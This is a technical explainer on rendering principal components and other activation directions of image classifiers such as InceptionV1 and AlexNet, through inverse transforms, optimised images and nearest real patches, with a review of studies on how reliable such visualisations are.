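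The mean activation can be just as artificial. With the earlier pair of filters, one for edges from dark to light and one for the reverse, at most one output can be positive after the ReLU. If the weighted sums are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the mean activation is about (0.4, 0.4). Every row from this layer passes through that point, even though no patch can produce it.

Such targets are acceptable because they change only the chosen component. A row made from real activations, ordered from the lowest score to the highest, would also vary in all the other components, and a person could easily name a change unrelated to the chosen one. *Inverting Visual Representations* (2016) gives a precedent for studying unnatural activations. It trains networks to reconstruct images from the features of AlexNet and other systems, then applies them to altered feature vectors, blends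 of two vectors and random vectors. Such a network returns a picture for any vector, so getting a picture does not show that the vector could occur.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* averages real activations instead of choosing points along a line, so its vectors can't contain negative values after a ReLU. An analyst could also use averages to check the line μ + t·v, by grouping the collected activations into narrow bands by their score on one component and averaging each band. If the scores on different components are independent, the averages fall close to the line. If the averages drift away from it, high scores on this component tend to come with particular scores on others, and points along the line miss that change.

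Principal component analysis doesn't guarantee that the scores are independent. Härkönen and colleagues measured the dependence between pairs of scores for their face generator as mutual information, the number of bits one score provides about another. It was at most 0.3 bits, compared with 6.9 to 8.7 bits in a single score, so it makes sense to study that generator's components separately. Dey and colleagues (2020) did not report a similar measurement for InceptionV1, where the ReLU gives some reason to expect stronger dependence.

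Nearly independent components can still interact. When Härkönen and colleagues varied two components together, one roughly corresponding to masculinity and the other to age, the two worked independently except that the network did not produce a "masculine little boy". Some directions, such as the one they labelled "baldness", also gave different results depending on the starting image, while head rotation worked on every head they tried.

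A row that passes through the mean can't show this, because it has only one starting point. To see what the component adds to a particular patch, an analyst could replace μ with that patch's activation vector a and use a + t·v. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, argues more broadly that variance alone can't capture much of the interesting information in activations, because that information depends on region or context. The survey also cites a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which principal components did worse than most other methods at steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, often by adding a multiple of a direction). The benchmark didn't test whether people can interpret the directions.

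### Inverting the other transforms

The formula μ + t·v is a special case of the inverse transform for principal components. If the columns of a matrix V are the components, the scores of an activation vector a are

s = Vᵀ(a − μ)

and the inverse is

a = μ + Vs

The inverse is exact when there are as many components as channels. The patch with activation vector (5.1, 5.2) has scores (5, 1.5), and (2, 1) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.5 × (−0.6, 0.8) returns (5.1, 5.2).

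If the analyst keeps only the first k components, the inverse returns the closest point those components can represent. With one component, the inverse reconstructs the same patch as (6, 4), with an error of 1.5. Härkönen and colleagues tested how such losses affect generated faces. The first 100 of 512 components capture 85 per cent of the variance, and the first 200 capture 92.5 per cent. Faces rebuilt from the first 100 scores kept nearly all their overall details, and the other 412 made small adjustments to shape and tone.

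This loss from dropping components affects real activations but not the sampled points, which score zero on every component except the one being sampled.

For independent component analysis (ICA), the inverse also multiplies the scores by a matrix and adds the mean. But because the directions need not be perpendicular, the direction that measures a score can differ from the direction that changes only that score. In the earlier example, fur shifts the activation vector by (2, 1) from the mean and wheels shift it by (0, 1). The amount of fur is then half the first channel, and the amount of wheels is the second channel minus half the first. To show more fur, the inverse moves along (2, 1), which leaves the amount of wheels unchanged. Moving along the first channel alone, the direction that measures fur, would also reduce the amount of wheels. If ICA keeps 16 components of a 64-channel layer,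 it typically discards the other 48 dimensions during whitening, and the inverse can't restore them.

Non-negative matrix factorisation has no mean to add back. If the other parts are all set to zero, the targets for a part h are t·h, so the row starts at zero activation and the later targets differ only in length. This matters for the 2020 results because Dey and colleagues matched images to targets by angle alone, which ignores length. They saw no meaningful variation along the NMF directions and suggested that the ban on negative values might be responsible. If they held the other parts at zero, their matching method would have produced this lack of variation for any part. Holding the other parts at their average amounts would make the direction change along the row.

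A sparse autoencoder's decoder serves as its inverse. Raising one feature from zero while the others stay at zero gives the decoder's constant offset plus a growing multiple of that feature's direction. As with NMF, the row extends in only one direction.

Locally linear embedding has no exact inverse, but blending nearby activations can approximate one. A program could find the activations whose embedded coordinates are closest to the sampled point, calculate the weights that best reproduce the point from those coordinates, and apply the same weights to the original activation vectors. For example, a sampled point midway between two patches with activation vectors (4, 2) and (6, 4) would become (5, 3). This works well where the patches are dense. A point with one extreme coordinate and zeros elsewhere may have no close neighbours, so the program would have to blend patches that have little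 in common.

Dey and colleagues used the scikit-learn library, which provides no inverse transform for LLE, and they do not explain how they obtained one. Their LLE pictures varied widely but followed no apparent pattern. Either the LLE coordinates or the substitute for the inverse could have caused this, so the result is weak evidence against curved coordinates in general.

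## Rendering a point by optimising an image

A classifier converts images to activations, and no formula reverses this process. In their 2020 version, Dey and colleagues therefore searched for an image that fits each target activation by making small, repeated changes to an artificial image.

### Changing the image step by step

The technique is gradient ascent. Unlike training, it changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. The program repeats four steps.

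1. Run the current image through the network up to the chosen layer and record its activations.
2. Calculate the objective, a single number that rises as the activations get closer to the target.
3. Calculate the gradient, which lists how fast the objective would rise if each pixel value rose.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, and return to the first step.

Suppose the objective is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The target is (6, 4) and the current image produces (1, 3), so the similarity is 0.79. The gradient with respect to the two channels is about (0.18, −0.06), so the first channel should rise and the second should fall. The second should fall even though it is already below its target of 4, because cosine similarity depends only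 on direction and the second channel is too large relative to the first. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, converts this gradient into a change for every pixel.

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) used the same kind of search to reconstruct photographs from their activations. It added momentum, which carries 0.9 of the previous step into the next, so the image keeps moving in directions that have helped several times in a row. A longer study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), ran 300 steps per image. On an ordinary processor, this took a few seconds for early layers and a few minutes for deep ones. Every picture needs its own search, so 16 components with 32 points each need 512 searches.

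### The same target at every position

A convolutional layer produces an activation vector at every position of its grid, but a sampled point is only one vector. Dey and colleagues used it as the target everywhere and maximised the mean cosine similarity:

(1 / wh) Σᵢ Σⱼ (a · a′ᵢⱼ) / (‖a‖ ‖a′ᵢⱼ‖)

Here a is the target, a′ᵢⱼ is the activation vector that the image produces at position (i, j), and w and h are the width and height of the grid.

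This objective leads to a repeating texture. The layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a pattern that raises the similarity at one position would also raise it at the others, and the search fills the frame with copies of it. The copies might be stripes for a first-layer target, and would be eyes for a deeper-layer target that corresponds to an eye. Their number and spacing depend largely on how they fit together, so a viewer shouldn't read them as attributes of the component.

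The image can usually reproduce the target only approximately. The grid in the first layer of InceptionV1 contains 802,816 numbers, while a 224 × 224 colour image has only 150,528 pixel values to adjust. Neighbouring positions also constrain each other. If the target corresponds to a sharp edge from dark to light, the image can't have one at every position, because it must turn dark again before the next edge. The search therefore produces a compromise that matches the target well on average across positions.

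Dey and colleagues also tried to reproduce the target at a single position, but found the pictures harder to interpret. They don't explain why, but in the first layer one possible reason is that each activation vector depends on only 49 pixels, about 0.1 per cent of the image. Using a single position would still be closer to how they collected the data, because each activation vector in their sample came from one patch.

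### Waves instead of pixels

When the program adjusted pixel values directly, the pictures looked like noise. Dey and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this would be less of a problem for networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause misclassification. For the ordinary InceptionV1, they had to add two things to the search.

The first is a Fourier parameterisation, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Some waves repeat only a few times across the frame and produce broad light and dark areas, while others alternate from one pixel to the next. The program optimises the image by adjusting the strength of each wave.

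Switching from pixels to waves doesn't exclude the noisy images, because any image can be written either way, but it affects which image the search reaches first. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. Dey and colleagues scaled the waves to equalise their energy, so a given change in a broad wave's coefficient alters the image more than the same change in a fine wave's. For example, if the scale is inversely proportional to frequency, a wave with 4 cycles across the image has ten times the scale of one with 40. If adding the same amount of either wave to the image would improve the objective equally, the objective is ten times as sensitive to the broad wave's coefficient, and each change in that coefficient has ten times the effect on the image. Under plain gradient ascent, the broad wave therefore grows 100 times as fast.

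The second addition is a small random affine transformation at each step, such as a shift, rotation or change of size. It disrupts patterns that work only at an exact alignment with the filters. For example, if a filter moves two pixels at a time over a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel swaps black and white under every position of the filter. The same shift changes only one pixel in twenty in a pattern of stripes 20 pixels wide. Fine noise therefore gains little over many steps, while broad patterns keep getting stronger.

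Both additions affect the picture. Random rotations, for example, favour patterns that still match the target at a slightly different angle, so two targets that differ only slightly in edge angle may produce nearly the same picture.

*Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Reinbold and Westermann, 2020) compared images optimised as pixels, as waves, and as waves scaled to favour low frequencies. The images looked notably different, but a method for working out the target from the finished image, described below, was equally accurate for all three. The images therefore carried the same information about the target.

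Such preferences can make the image match the target much less closely, as Mahendran and Vedaldi found in their 2014 experiments on a close copy of AlexNet. Their objective included a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. Making this penalty 100 times stronger raised the average error from 10.0 to 40.8 per cent in the first convolutional layer, but only from 5.3 to 8.5 per cent in the last layer. With a much weaker penalty, reconstructions from deep layers still matched their targets very closely but barely resembled natural images.

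In a 2015 study, 13 people compared reconstructions made with different penalties. They found that some smoothing always helped, and that strong smoothing helped most for very deep layers. In this experiment, smoothness therefore reduced accuracy most in the early layers, which Dey and colleagues studied in 2020. A Fourier parameterisation has no explicit penalty, so it may reduce accuracy less there.

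### What cosine similarity ignores

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the targets (3, 2) and (6, 4) are equivalent. This matters for a row of pictures because the sampled points are evenly spaced in distance, not in angle. The five targets worked out earlier show how much the two spacings can differ.

| Neighbouring targets | Distance | Angle | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, −0.8) and (1.2, 0.4) | 2 | 135° | −0.71 |
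| (1.2, 0.4) and (2.8, 1.6) | 2 | 11.3° | 0.981 |
| (2.8, 1.6) and (4.4, 2.8) | 2 | 2.7° | 0.9989 |
| (4.4, 2.8) and (6, 4) | 2 | 1.2° | 0.9998 |

The last two targets are as far apart as any other neighbours, but an image that matches one perfectly has a similarity of 0.9998 with the other, so the optimisation does almost nothing to make the two pictures differ. A viewer would see an abrupt change at the start of the row and very little afterwards, and might conclude that the component acts like a switch.

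The abrupt change happens where the line μ + t·v passes closest to the origin. In this example, that point has a score of −2.2 and lies 0.4 from the origin. Further along the line in either direction, the targets turn towards v or −v and then hardly change direction. If the mean activation were zero, the line would pass through the origin, where the cosine is undefined, and the rest of the row would contain only two distinct target directions, v and −v. This could easily happen with components fitted to weighted sums that are centred near zero.

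The length of an activation vector often carries information a viewer would want. In a layer without bias terms, doubling the contrast of a patch doubles its weighted sums, so faint and strong versions of the same stripes produce vectors with the same direction. If the rendering uses only direction, a component that represents the strength of a pattern could look constant.

The first target, (−0.4, −0.8), causes a different problem if the activations are taken after a ReLU, which makes them non-negative. The closest activation an image can produce is then (0, 0), where cosine similarity is undefined. The highest cosine similarity an image can reach is −0.45, by activating only the first channel, at any strength. The image would then show a pattern for that channel even though its target value is negative.

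Mahendran and Vedaldi describe a similar difficulty with the templates of an older type of object detector. The templates contain negative numbers, but the image features they weight do not, so no image has features equal to a template. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead look for an image that maximises the detector's score.

For their pictures of averaged activations, the makers of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used a different objective:

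(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Here h is the activation vector that the image produces and v is the target. The formula multiplies the dot product by the cosine similarity n times. For example, let v be the direction of (6, 4), scaled to length 1, and let n be 2. An image that produces (10, 0) has a dot product of 8.3, and an image that produces (6, 4) has a dot product of 7.2. But the full objective is higher for the second image, 7.2 compared with 5.8, because its activation vector points in the same direction as v.

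This objective gives a higher value to stronger activations, but the length of the target v still doesn't affect which image scores highest. Doubling v doubles the value for every image and leaves their order unchanged. The last two pictures in the row would still be almost identical, and both would show the pattern at whatever strength the search could reach.

A simple alternative is the squared distance between the activation and the target, divided by the target's squared length, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used for reconstruction. It distinguishes the last two targets, since an image that produces (4.4, 2.8) when the target is (6, 4) has an error of 4/52, or 7.7 per cent. But in their 2015 experiments, the error for AlexNet typically remained between 10 and 20 per cent even when they gave the match a large weight. With 32 pictures covering the same range, the last two targets would differ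 by only 0.13 per cent on this measure. Neighbouring pictures could still differ in the intended way if their searches missed their targets in similar ways, but this measure does not guarantee that they will.

### Many images for one activation

Different images can match the same target perfectly. In the first layer of InceptionV1, the 64 weighted sums at a position depend on 147 pixel values, so at least 83 independent changes to the patch leave the sums unchanged. Setting a target at every position restricts the image much more, but deeper layers also discard details such as exact position, so those details can vary.

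Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this freedom by reconstructing each of 24 photographs from 24 different random starting images. Except with the strongest smoothing, the errors of each photograph's 24 reconstructions had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so the searches had found different images that matched about equally well. In most cases, the network gave more than 80 per cent of the reconstructions the same label as the original photograph.

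The differences between reconstructions were larger for deeper layers. The first few layers preserved the photograph almost exactly. In VGG-VD, a deeper network than AlexNet, reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer differed slightly in the position of the legs. Those from a fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. For an abstract painting, the texture stayed similar, but the corners, edges and coloured patches moved.

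A difference between two neighbouring pictures in a component's row may therefore come from their starting images rather than their targets. An analyst can check this by rendering each point several times. A change along the row is convincing only if it is larger than the variation between renderings of the same point. Starting every search from the same random image would make the row smoother but would also hide this variation.

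### How far the image misses its target

Reinbold and Westermann tested how closely finished images reproduce their target directions. For a 512-channel layer in the middle of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), they sampled 150 target directions with non-negative entries and added another 150 that each selected a single channel. They used the activation atlas's objective with n = 2 and ran 3,500 optimisation steps per image. The images' activations, pooled over all positions, still typically pointed about 45 degrees away from the target (a cosine similarity of about 0.7).

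A miss of 45 degrees is far larger than the 1.2 degrees between the last two targets in the example. Even so, Reinbold and Westermann could recover the target from the finished image to within about 10 degrees. The search stops where no small change to the image raises the objective, so the gradient there is close to zero. They therefore calculate which target direction would make the gradient smallest for that image.

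An image of stripes might activate a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. The activations alone can't show which detector the image was made for. However, an image of crosses would activate the cross detector more strongly, so the stripes aren't the best image for that detector, though they may be the best for the stripe detector. An optimised image therefore reveals more about which activations are hard to increase further than about which activations it produces.

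Reinbold and Westermann also found that when they optimised only the dot product, recovery became worse as they increased the number of channels. Beyond 256 channels in the InceptionV1 layer, most recovered directions were at right angles to the true target. An image optimised for the dot product alone may therefore show much less about its target direction, which is a good reason to include cosine similarity in the objective.

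Points along a component can be harder to reach than the targets in this test because they may contain negative values, which a ReLU cannot output. For activations taken after a ReLU, the highest possible cosine similarity is the length of the target's positive part divided by its full length. If half of the target's squared length comes from negative entries, the similarity cannot exceed 0.71.

Dey and colleagues do not report how close their images came to the targets. An analyst can easily measure this by putting each finished image back through the network, calculating its average score on the component, and checking whether the scores rise along the row. If the scores do not rise, the images do not show the component, even if they are easy to name.

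### Evidence that optimised images can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately altered InceptionV1 so that its optimised images no longer matched its behaviour. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images with 99.49 per cent accuracy. For photographs, the altered network passes on the signal of the original unit, such as a feather detector. For optimised images, it passes on the signal of another unit, such as a doughnut detector, so someone who visualises the feather unit sees a doughnut. Replacing the optimised images of the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

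This shows that an optimised image can be entirely unrelated to how a network handles photographs, but nobody deliberately builds such a circuit into an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar separation in an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated images for its output classes and compared the activations at every layer with those of photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two-thirds of the network, the optimised images scored roughly 0, meaning that the activations for an image generated for "cat" were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

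The result is a strong reason for caution about pictures of deep layers. It is weaker evidence against Dey and colleagues' pictures, because they optimised for the first two layers. An image for the first layer has no earlier layers that could process it differently. Dey and colleagues also set a whole vector as the target, whereas Geirhos and colleagues maximised one output at a time, which leaves the other channels freer to vary.

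Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the inputs with the highest and lowest response are not enough to predict a unit's response to other inputs, even approximately. This applies even to a weighted sum of two pixels. Suppose the pixels range from 0 to 1, and two units have the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each unit has its highest response, 1, when both pixels are 1, and its lowest, 0, when both are 0, so pictures of these extremes would be identical for the two units. But for the input (1, 0), the first unit's response is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

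The proof doesn't directly cover a row of pictures, which also includes points between the extremes. Still, 32 artificial images can't determine how a layer responds to every photograph. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore what a network might represent, not to confirm a hypothesis, and advise combining them with dataset examples. This is a problem for the 2020 test on InceptionV1, because the researchers looked through the pictures for attributes they already expected.

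### Newer ways to generate the image

The reconstruction networks in *Inverting Visual Representations* are fast once trained because they don't need a separate search for every image. Dosovitskiy and Brox used them to recover the colours and rough contours of an image even from a classifier's final class probabilities. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such a network may return an average of the many possible images. If a bird could be on the left or on the right, the average contains a faint bird on both sides.

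Diffusion models can avoid this averaging. They generate an image by starting with noise and removing it over many steps. *FeatInv* (2025) uses one to learn a probabilistic mapping from a layer's activations to images, so the same activations can yield several different images. Comparing these images can show which details the layer does not determine. However, because the diffusion model has learned what photographs look like, it may add convincing details that the target does not specify.

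*VITAL* (2025) keeps the step-by-step search but changes the objective. It takes a set of real reference images, usually 50, and optimises an artificial image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as theirs. To compare distributions, it sorts the values of each channel and matches them by rank. If a channel has the values (3, 1, 2) at three positions of the artificial image, and the averaged, sorted values of the reference images are (0, 4, 5), then 3 is compared with 5, 2 with 4 and 1 with 0, which gives a mean squared error of 3. Minimising this error pushes the image towards the reference images' mixture of responses without fixing where each response occurs.

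VITAL's measured gains are large for output classes. In tests on ResNet-50, another image classifier, *VITAL* used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to identify each image's intended class. CLIP's top prediction was correct for 66.6 per cent of VITAL's images and 69.1 per cent of real photographs. The figure was 6.7 per cent for a Fourier method similar to the one Dey and colleagues used, and 12.9 per cent for MACO, a newer variant that fixes the strength of each wave. Two user studies also found VITAL's images easier to interpret.

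Part of this advantage comes from the reference images. When the researchers corrupted some of them, CLIP's accuracy fell as low as 47.3 per cent. The optimised images therefore reflect the reference images as well as the network, and a recognisable optimised image does not by itself show that the network uses everything in it.

The gains are smaller for neurons inside the network, which are closer to the principal components considered here. Across 90 neurons, *VITAL* compared artificial images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. The chance that an artificial image activated the neuron more strongly than one of these photographs was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The comparison is demanding, but the older methods usually failed to activate the neuron as strongly as its best photographs did.

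*VITAL* also visualises directions that combine several neurons. These directions come from CRAFT, a method for finding concepts in a network's activations, rather than from principal component analysis. The same procedure could visualise a principal component, but it would show the direction as a whole rather than a series of points along it. To render separate points, an analyst could choose reference images whose activations lie close to each point, but those images could also be shown directly, without generating anything. *FeatInv* works with an entire grid of activations, so the analyst would first have to expand each sampled point into a grid. Repeating the point at every position, as Dey and colleagues did, would give a grid that photographs rarely or never produce, and a model trained on photographs might handle it badly.

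## Rendering a point with real image patches

The 2025 version of the method searches a large collection of photographs for patches whose activations are close to the target activation, and shows those patches instead of generating images.

### Finding the nearest patches

The search needs a table of activation vectors like the one used to fit the components, with the source image and position recorded for each row. For each target, the program calculates the Euclidean distance to every vector in the table and keeps the k nearest vectors. It then crops each vector's receptive field from its source image. If the analyst samples m points between the lowest and highest scores on a component, the finished row of patches has m groups of k.

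Simple arithmetic gives the pixels to cut out for each patch. In the first layer of a common version of AlexNet, the filters span 11 × 11 pixels, move four pixels at a time and start two pixels outside the image. If positions and pixels are counted from zero, position (10, 10) on the grid covers pixels 38 to 48 in both directions.

The search also takes much less compute than optimising an image for every point. Comparing one point with a million vectors of 64 numbers requires about 64 million subtractions and squarings. For 16 components with 32 points each, the total is about 33 billion, which a laptop can do in minutes.

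Dey and colleagues provide an interactive page where anyone can browse the results for every layer of AlexNet, every residual block of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and ten layers of ViT-B/16. The ResNets are deeper convolutional networks made of blocks that add their output to their input. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and lets the activations for each square depend on all the others. The page shows both single neurons and components for AlexNet, but only components for the other three networks. The measurements and the user study cover only AlexNet, so the results for the other networks illustrate the method but don't test it.

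### Matching distance instead of taking the highest scores

A more common way to illustrate a neuron is to show the patches that activate it most. In a university lecture, Krishna (2025) describes choosing a layer and a channel, running many images through the network, recording the channel's values, and showing the patches with the highest ones. An analyst could do the same with a component's scores. The 2025 version matches distance instead, because the highest-scoring patches make it harder to isolate the effect of a single direction.

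To see why, let s₁, …, s_c be a patch's scores on all c components of a layer. The target has a score of t on the first component and zero on the others. Since the components are perpendicular and have length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared distance:

d² = (t − s₁)² + s₂² + s₃² + … + s_c²

The first term is small if the patch has the intended score, and the others are small if it is close to average in everything else.

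Suppose a layer has two components and the target is 5 on the first and 0 on the second. A patch with scores (5, 4) matches the target exactly on the first component, but its squared distance is 0 + 16 = 16. A patch with scores (3, 1) has a squared distance of only 4 + 1 = 5. The search therefore selects the second patch over the first, although it scores lower on the first component. The first patch would be the closer of the two only for targets above 7.75, so it could set the upper end of the row and still never appear in it.

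The formula also guarantees that the row is in the right order. If L is a patch's distance from the mean activation, then d² = t² − 2ts₁ + L², so the nearest patch is the one with the smallest L² − 2ts₁. As t rises, a high s₁ counts for more, so neither the score of the nearest patch nor the average score of the k nearest patches can fall along the row. This guarantee doesn't apply to optimised images. Even with real patches, a person may not be able to see what changes as the scores rise.

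Unlike cosine similarity, Euclidean distance also distinguishes faint and strong versions of the same pattern.

It is also useful to show patches from below the top of the range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that a high activation threshold reveals only some of the concepts a neuron responds to, and can make a layer look uninterpretable when it is interpretable at lower activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) finds that a neuron's highest activations account for little of its causal effect, and that lower ones often come from very different inputs. Both papers study neurons, but components could easily have the same problem. A row of nearest patches covers the middle of the range, but it can still miss patches that score moderately on the chosen component and highly on others.

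### When the nearest patch is far away

The search is less precise in a real layer than in the two-component example, because a real layer has many other components, and together they can outweigh the one under study. Suppose a layer has 64 independent, normally distributed scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the target score is 4.9, about the highest to expect in a million patches. By a rough calculation, the closest of the million patches typically scores only about 2.7, so the last patch in the row would have little more than half the intended score. That patch would lie about 5.8 from the target, farther than the mean activation, which is 4.9 away.

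In this case, the highest-scoring patch would be further from the target, at a distance of about 7.9. But the component would account for about 28 per cent of that patch's squared distance from the mean, compared with about 20 per cent for the nearest patch. For a weak component, picking the patch nearest the target can therefore make the chosen attribute less prominent.

Rendering a point with real patches works much better for a strong component. If the component has a standard deviation of 3 and the target score is 14.7, the nearest patch typically scores about 12.4, and the component accounts for about 80 per cent of the patch's squared distance from the mean. Real scores are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that the rows become less reliable further down the list of components.

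Analysts should therefore report the distance beside each patch, preferably with (t − s₁)² separate from the rest. In the earlier example, the patch with scores (3, 1) has a squared distance of 5, and 4 of that is because its score on the component is too low. Analysts also need a baseline to compare distances with, such as the typical distance between a collected activation and its nearest neighbour.

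Distances also reveal gaps in the data. In the earlier example, a corrupted file scores 25 and all other scores lie between −3 and 5, so the five targets are −3, 4, 11, 18 and 25. If the patches' scores on the other components are close to zero, the nearest patch to 11 is an ordinary one with a score of 5, and the nearest patch to both 18 and 25 is the corrupted file. The distances for 11 and 18 are about 6 and 7, which shows that no photographs lie near those points. An optimised image would show an invented pattern there instead.

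### What else a patch contains

A real patch can only show a pattern as it occurs in the photographs. If alternating red and white stripes appear in a collection only on barber's poles, a component that measures this alternation will look like a barber's pole detector. A larger and more varied collection reduces this problem, and the analyst can search for patches in a different collection from the one used to fit the components.

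Showing k patches for each point helps readers distinguish what the patches have in common from incidental content. If one patch contains a clock, another a tyre and a third a plate, the component may be related to round outlines. This comparison works only if the incidental content varies. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so even many patches may not show which of the two matters.

Incidental content also grows with depth, because the patches get larger. The sizes below follow from AlexNet's filters and pooling steps.

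| Convolutional layer | Receptive field in pixels | Share of a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 × 11 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 51 × 51 | 5% |
| 3 | 99 × 99 | 20% |
| 4 | 131 × 131 | 34% |
| 5 | 163 × 163 | 53% |

The receptive field is the whole image in AlexNet's fully connected layers and in ViT-B/16 from its first layer onwards. A patch from these layers is therefore a whole photograph, and the viewer has to guess which part of it produced the score.

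A patch also makes its edges look more important than they are. Two successive layers of 3 × 3 filters have a receptive field of 5 × 5 pixels. The centre pixel can affect the result through nine positions in the intermediate layer, but a corner pixel through only one. The centre therefore usually has much more influence than a corner, although both are equally visible in the patch.

### Real and optimised images in tests with people

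Researchers have tested whether real images are easier to interpret than optimised ones for single channels. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Borowski and colleagues showed people example images for a channel and asked which of two new images activated it more. Real photographs helped people more than optimised images did. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), replicated this finding online with a subset of the channels.

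A weakness of this task is that someone who thinks a channel detects dog faces will often choose correctly even if it detects only the eyes, because most photographs that show one also show the other. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the channel and had to choose the copy that activated it more.

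The experiment sampled channels from nine layers. Each of its five conditions had 50 online participants, who each completed 18 main trials. Participants gave most answers within 6 to 10 seconds in the conditions with reference images. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two expert participants |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Real photographs | 67% | 73% |
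| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred outside the most important area | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Zimmermann and colleagues give ranges of 3 or 4 percentage points on each side of the online figures. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. The experts were the paper's two first authors, so their higher score with photographs is weak evidence. Simple rules did almost as well as the participants. Always choosing the copy with the main object less covered gave 63 per cent, and so did always choosing the copy where the square covered the less varied area.

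Photographs did make people's answers more consistent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of participants scored 0.33 with photographs and 0.14 with optimised images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more familiar with photographs and so take more consistent information from them. But accuracy was the same with both kinds of image, and people can agree on a wrong interpretation.

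Together, the two experiments are good evidence that replacing optimised images with real ones does not make a channel harder to understand. They also suggest that neither kind of image gives people a precise idea of what a channel responds to. Blurring the irrelevant parts of the photographs did not help, so irrelevant content is probably not the only obstacle.

The results apply only indirectly to rows of patches along a component. The experiments used the images that activate a channel most, without intermediate points or distance matching. A row gives the viewer more to compare, which may help, but its patches may have weaker scores than the best examples.

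### Colouring a photograph by its component scores

Another technique uses principal components to show which parts of a whole photograph have high scores. In *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Bakken, Kvam and colleagues run a batch of images through VGG16, an image classifier, and take the output of its last convolutional layer. They treat the activations at each position in each image as a separate vector and compute the principal components of all the vectors in the batch. Each position's scores on the first three components become its red, green and blue values.

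This gives a coarse grid of colours, which they enlarge to the size of the photograph. They also add up the activations of earlier layers at each position and multiply the colours by this total, which suppresses the background. In a batch of six photographs of dogs and cats, the dogs, the cats and the background came out in different colours. When they processed a single photograph, the colours instead separated parts such as the ears and the nose.

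The colours depend on the batch because the components do. A 224 × 224 image gives a 14 × 14 grid in this layer, so six images supply only 1,176 activation vectors, each with 512 numbers. Red may represent different things in different batches. Bakken and colleagues use this dependence deliberately. In a batch with one photograph from each of 20 classes, the animals had similar colours. In a batch of only animals, cats and dogs separated clearly from cows, horses and sheep.

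Bakken and colleagues also used the technique to investigate why VGG16 had labelled a springer spaniel in water as a goose. They processed the photograph together with three correctly classified spaniels and three geese. The misclassified dog's head had the same red as the other spaniels, but the rest of its body had a strong green like the geese instead. They concluded that the water probably caused the mistake by hiding parts of the dog's body. This is plausible, but the colours alone can't confirm it. A more direct test would be to hide the same parts of a correctly classified spaniel and see whether the label changes.

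The colours show where a component is active, but they do not show what each score looks like. Two objects in the same shade of red share something along the first component, but the viewer still has to work out what. Brightness is also ambiguous because it multiplies the score by the total of the activations from earlier layers, so a score of 2 with a total of 3 gives the same value as a score of 6 with a total of 1.

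An analyst could therefore combine nearest patches with colours. After fitting the components once to the full table, they could find the nearest patches for each point, then colour each position in the photographs containing those patches by its score on the same component. In a deep layer, this would help show which positions have high scores, although each score would still depend on a large part of the photograph.

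## What the images show and miss when the features are known

A person still has to decide what changes along the row of images, however the points are rendered. In 2020, Dey and colleagues checked whether they could find the attributes they expected, first in an artificial layer and then in the first two layers of InceptionV1.

### A bank of artificial stripe detectors

The artificial layer consists of 28 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. Filters like this occur in the early stages of both the human visual system and trained convolutional networks. The weight at position (x, y) is a bell-shaped window multiplied by a wave:

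g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The frequency 1/λ is the number of stripes per pixel, θ is their angle, and the phase ψ shifts them within the window. All the filters have the same window, with σ = 2 pixels and γ = 1.

Phase is the least familiar of these attributes. In a filter with vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, a phase of 0 gives the middle row the weights (0, −0.61, 0, 1, 0, −0.61, 0), so the filter responds to a light line. At −90°, the weights are (0.32, 0, −0.88, 0, 0.88, 0, −0.32), so it responds to an edge that is dark on the left and light on the right. At 90°, these weights change sign, and the filter responds to an edge that is light on the left and dark on the right.

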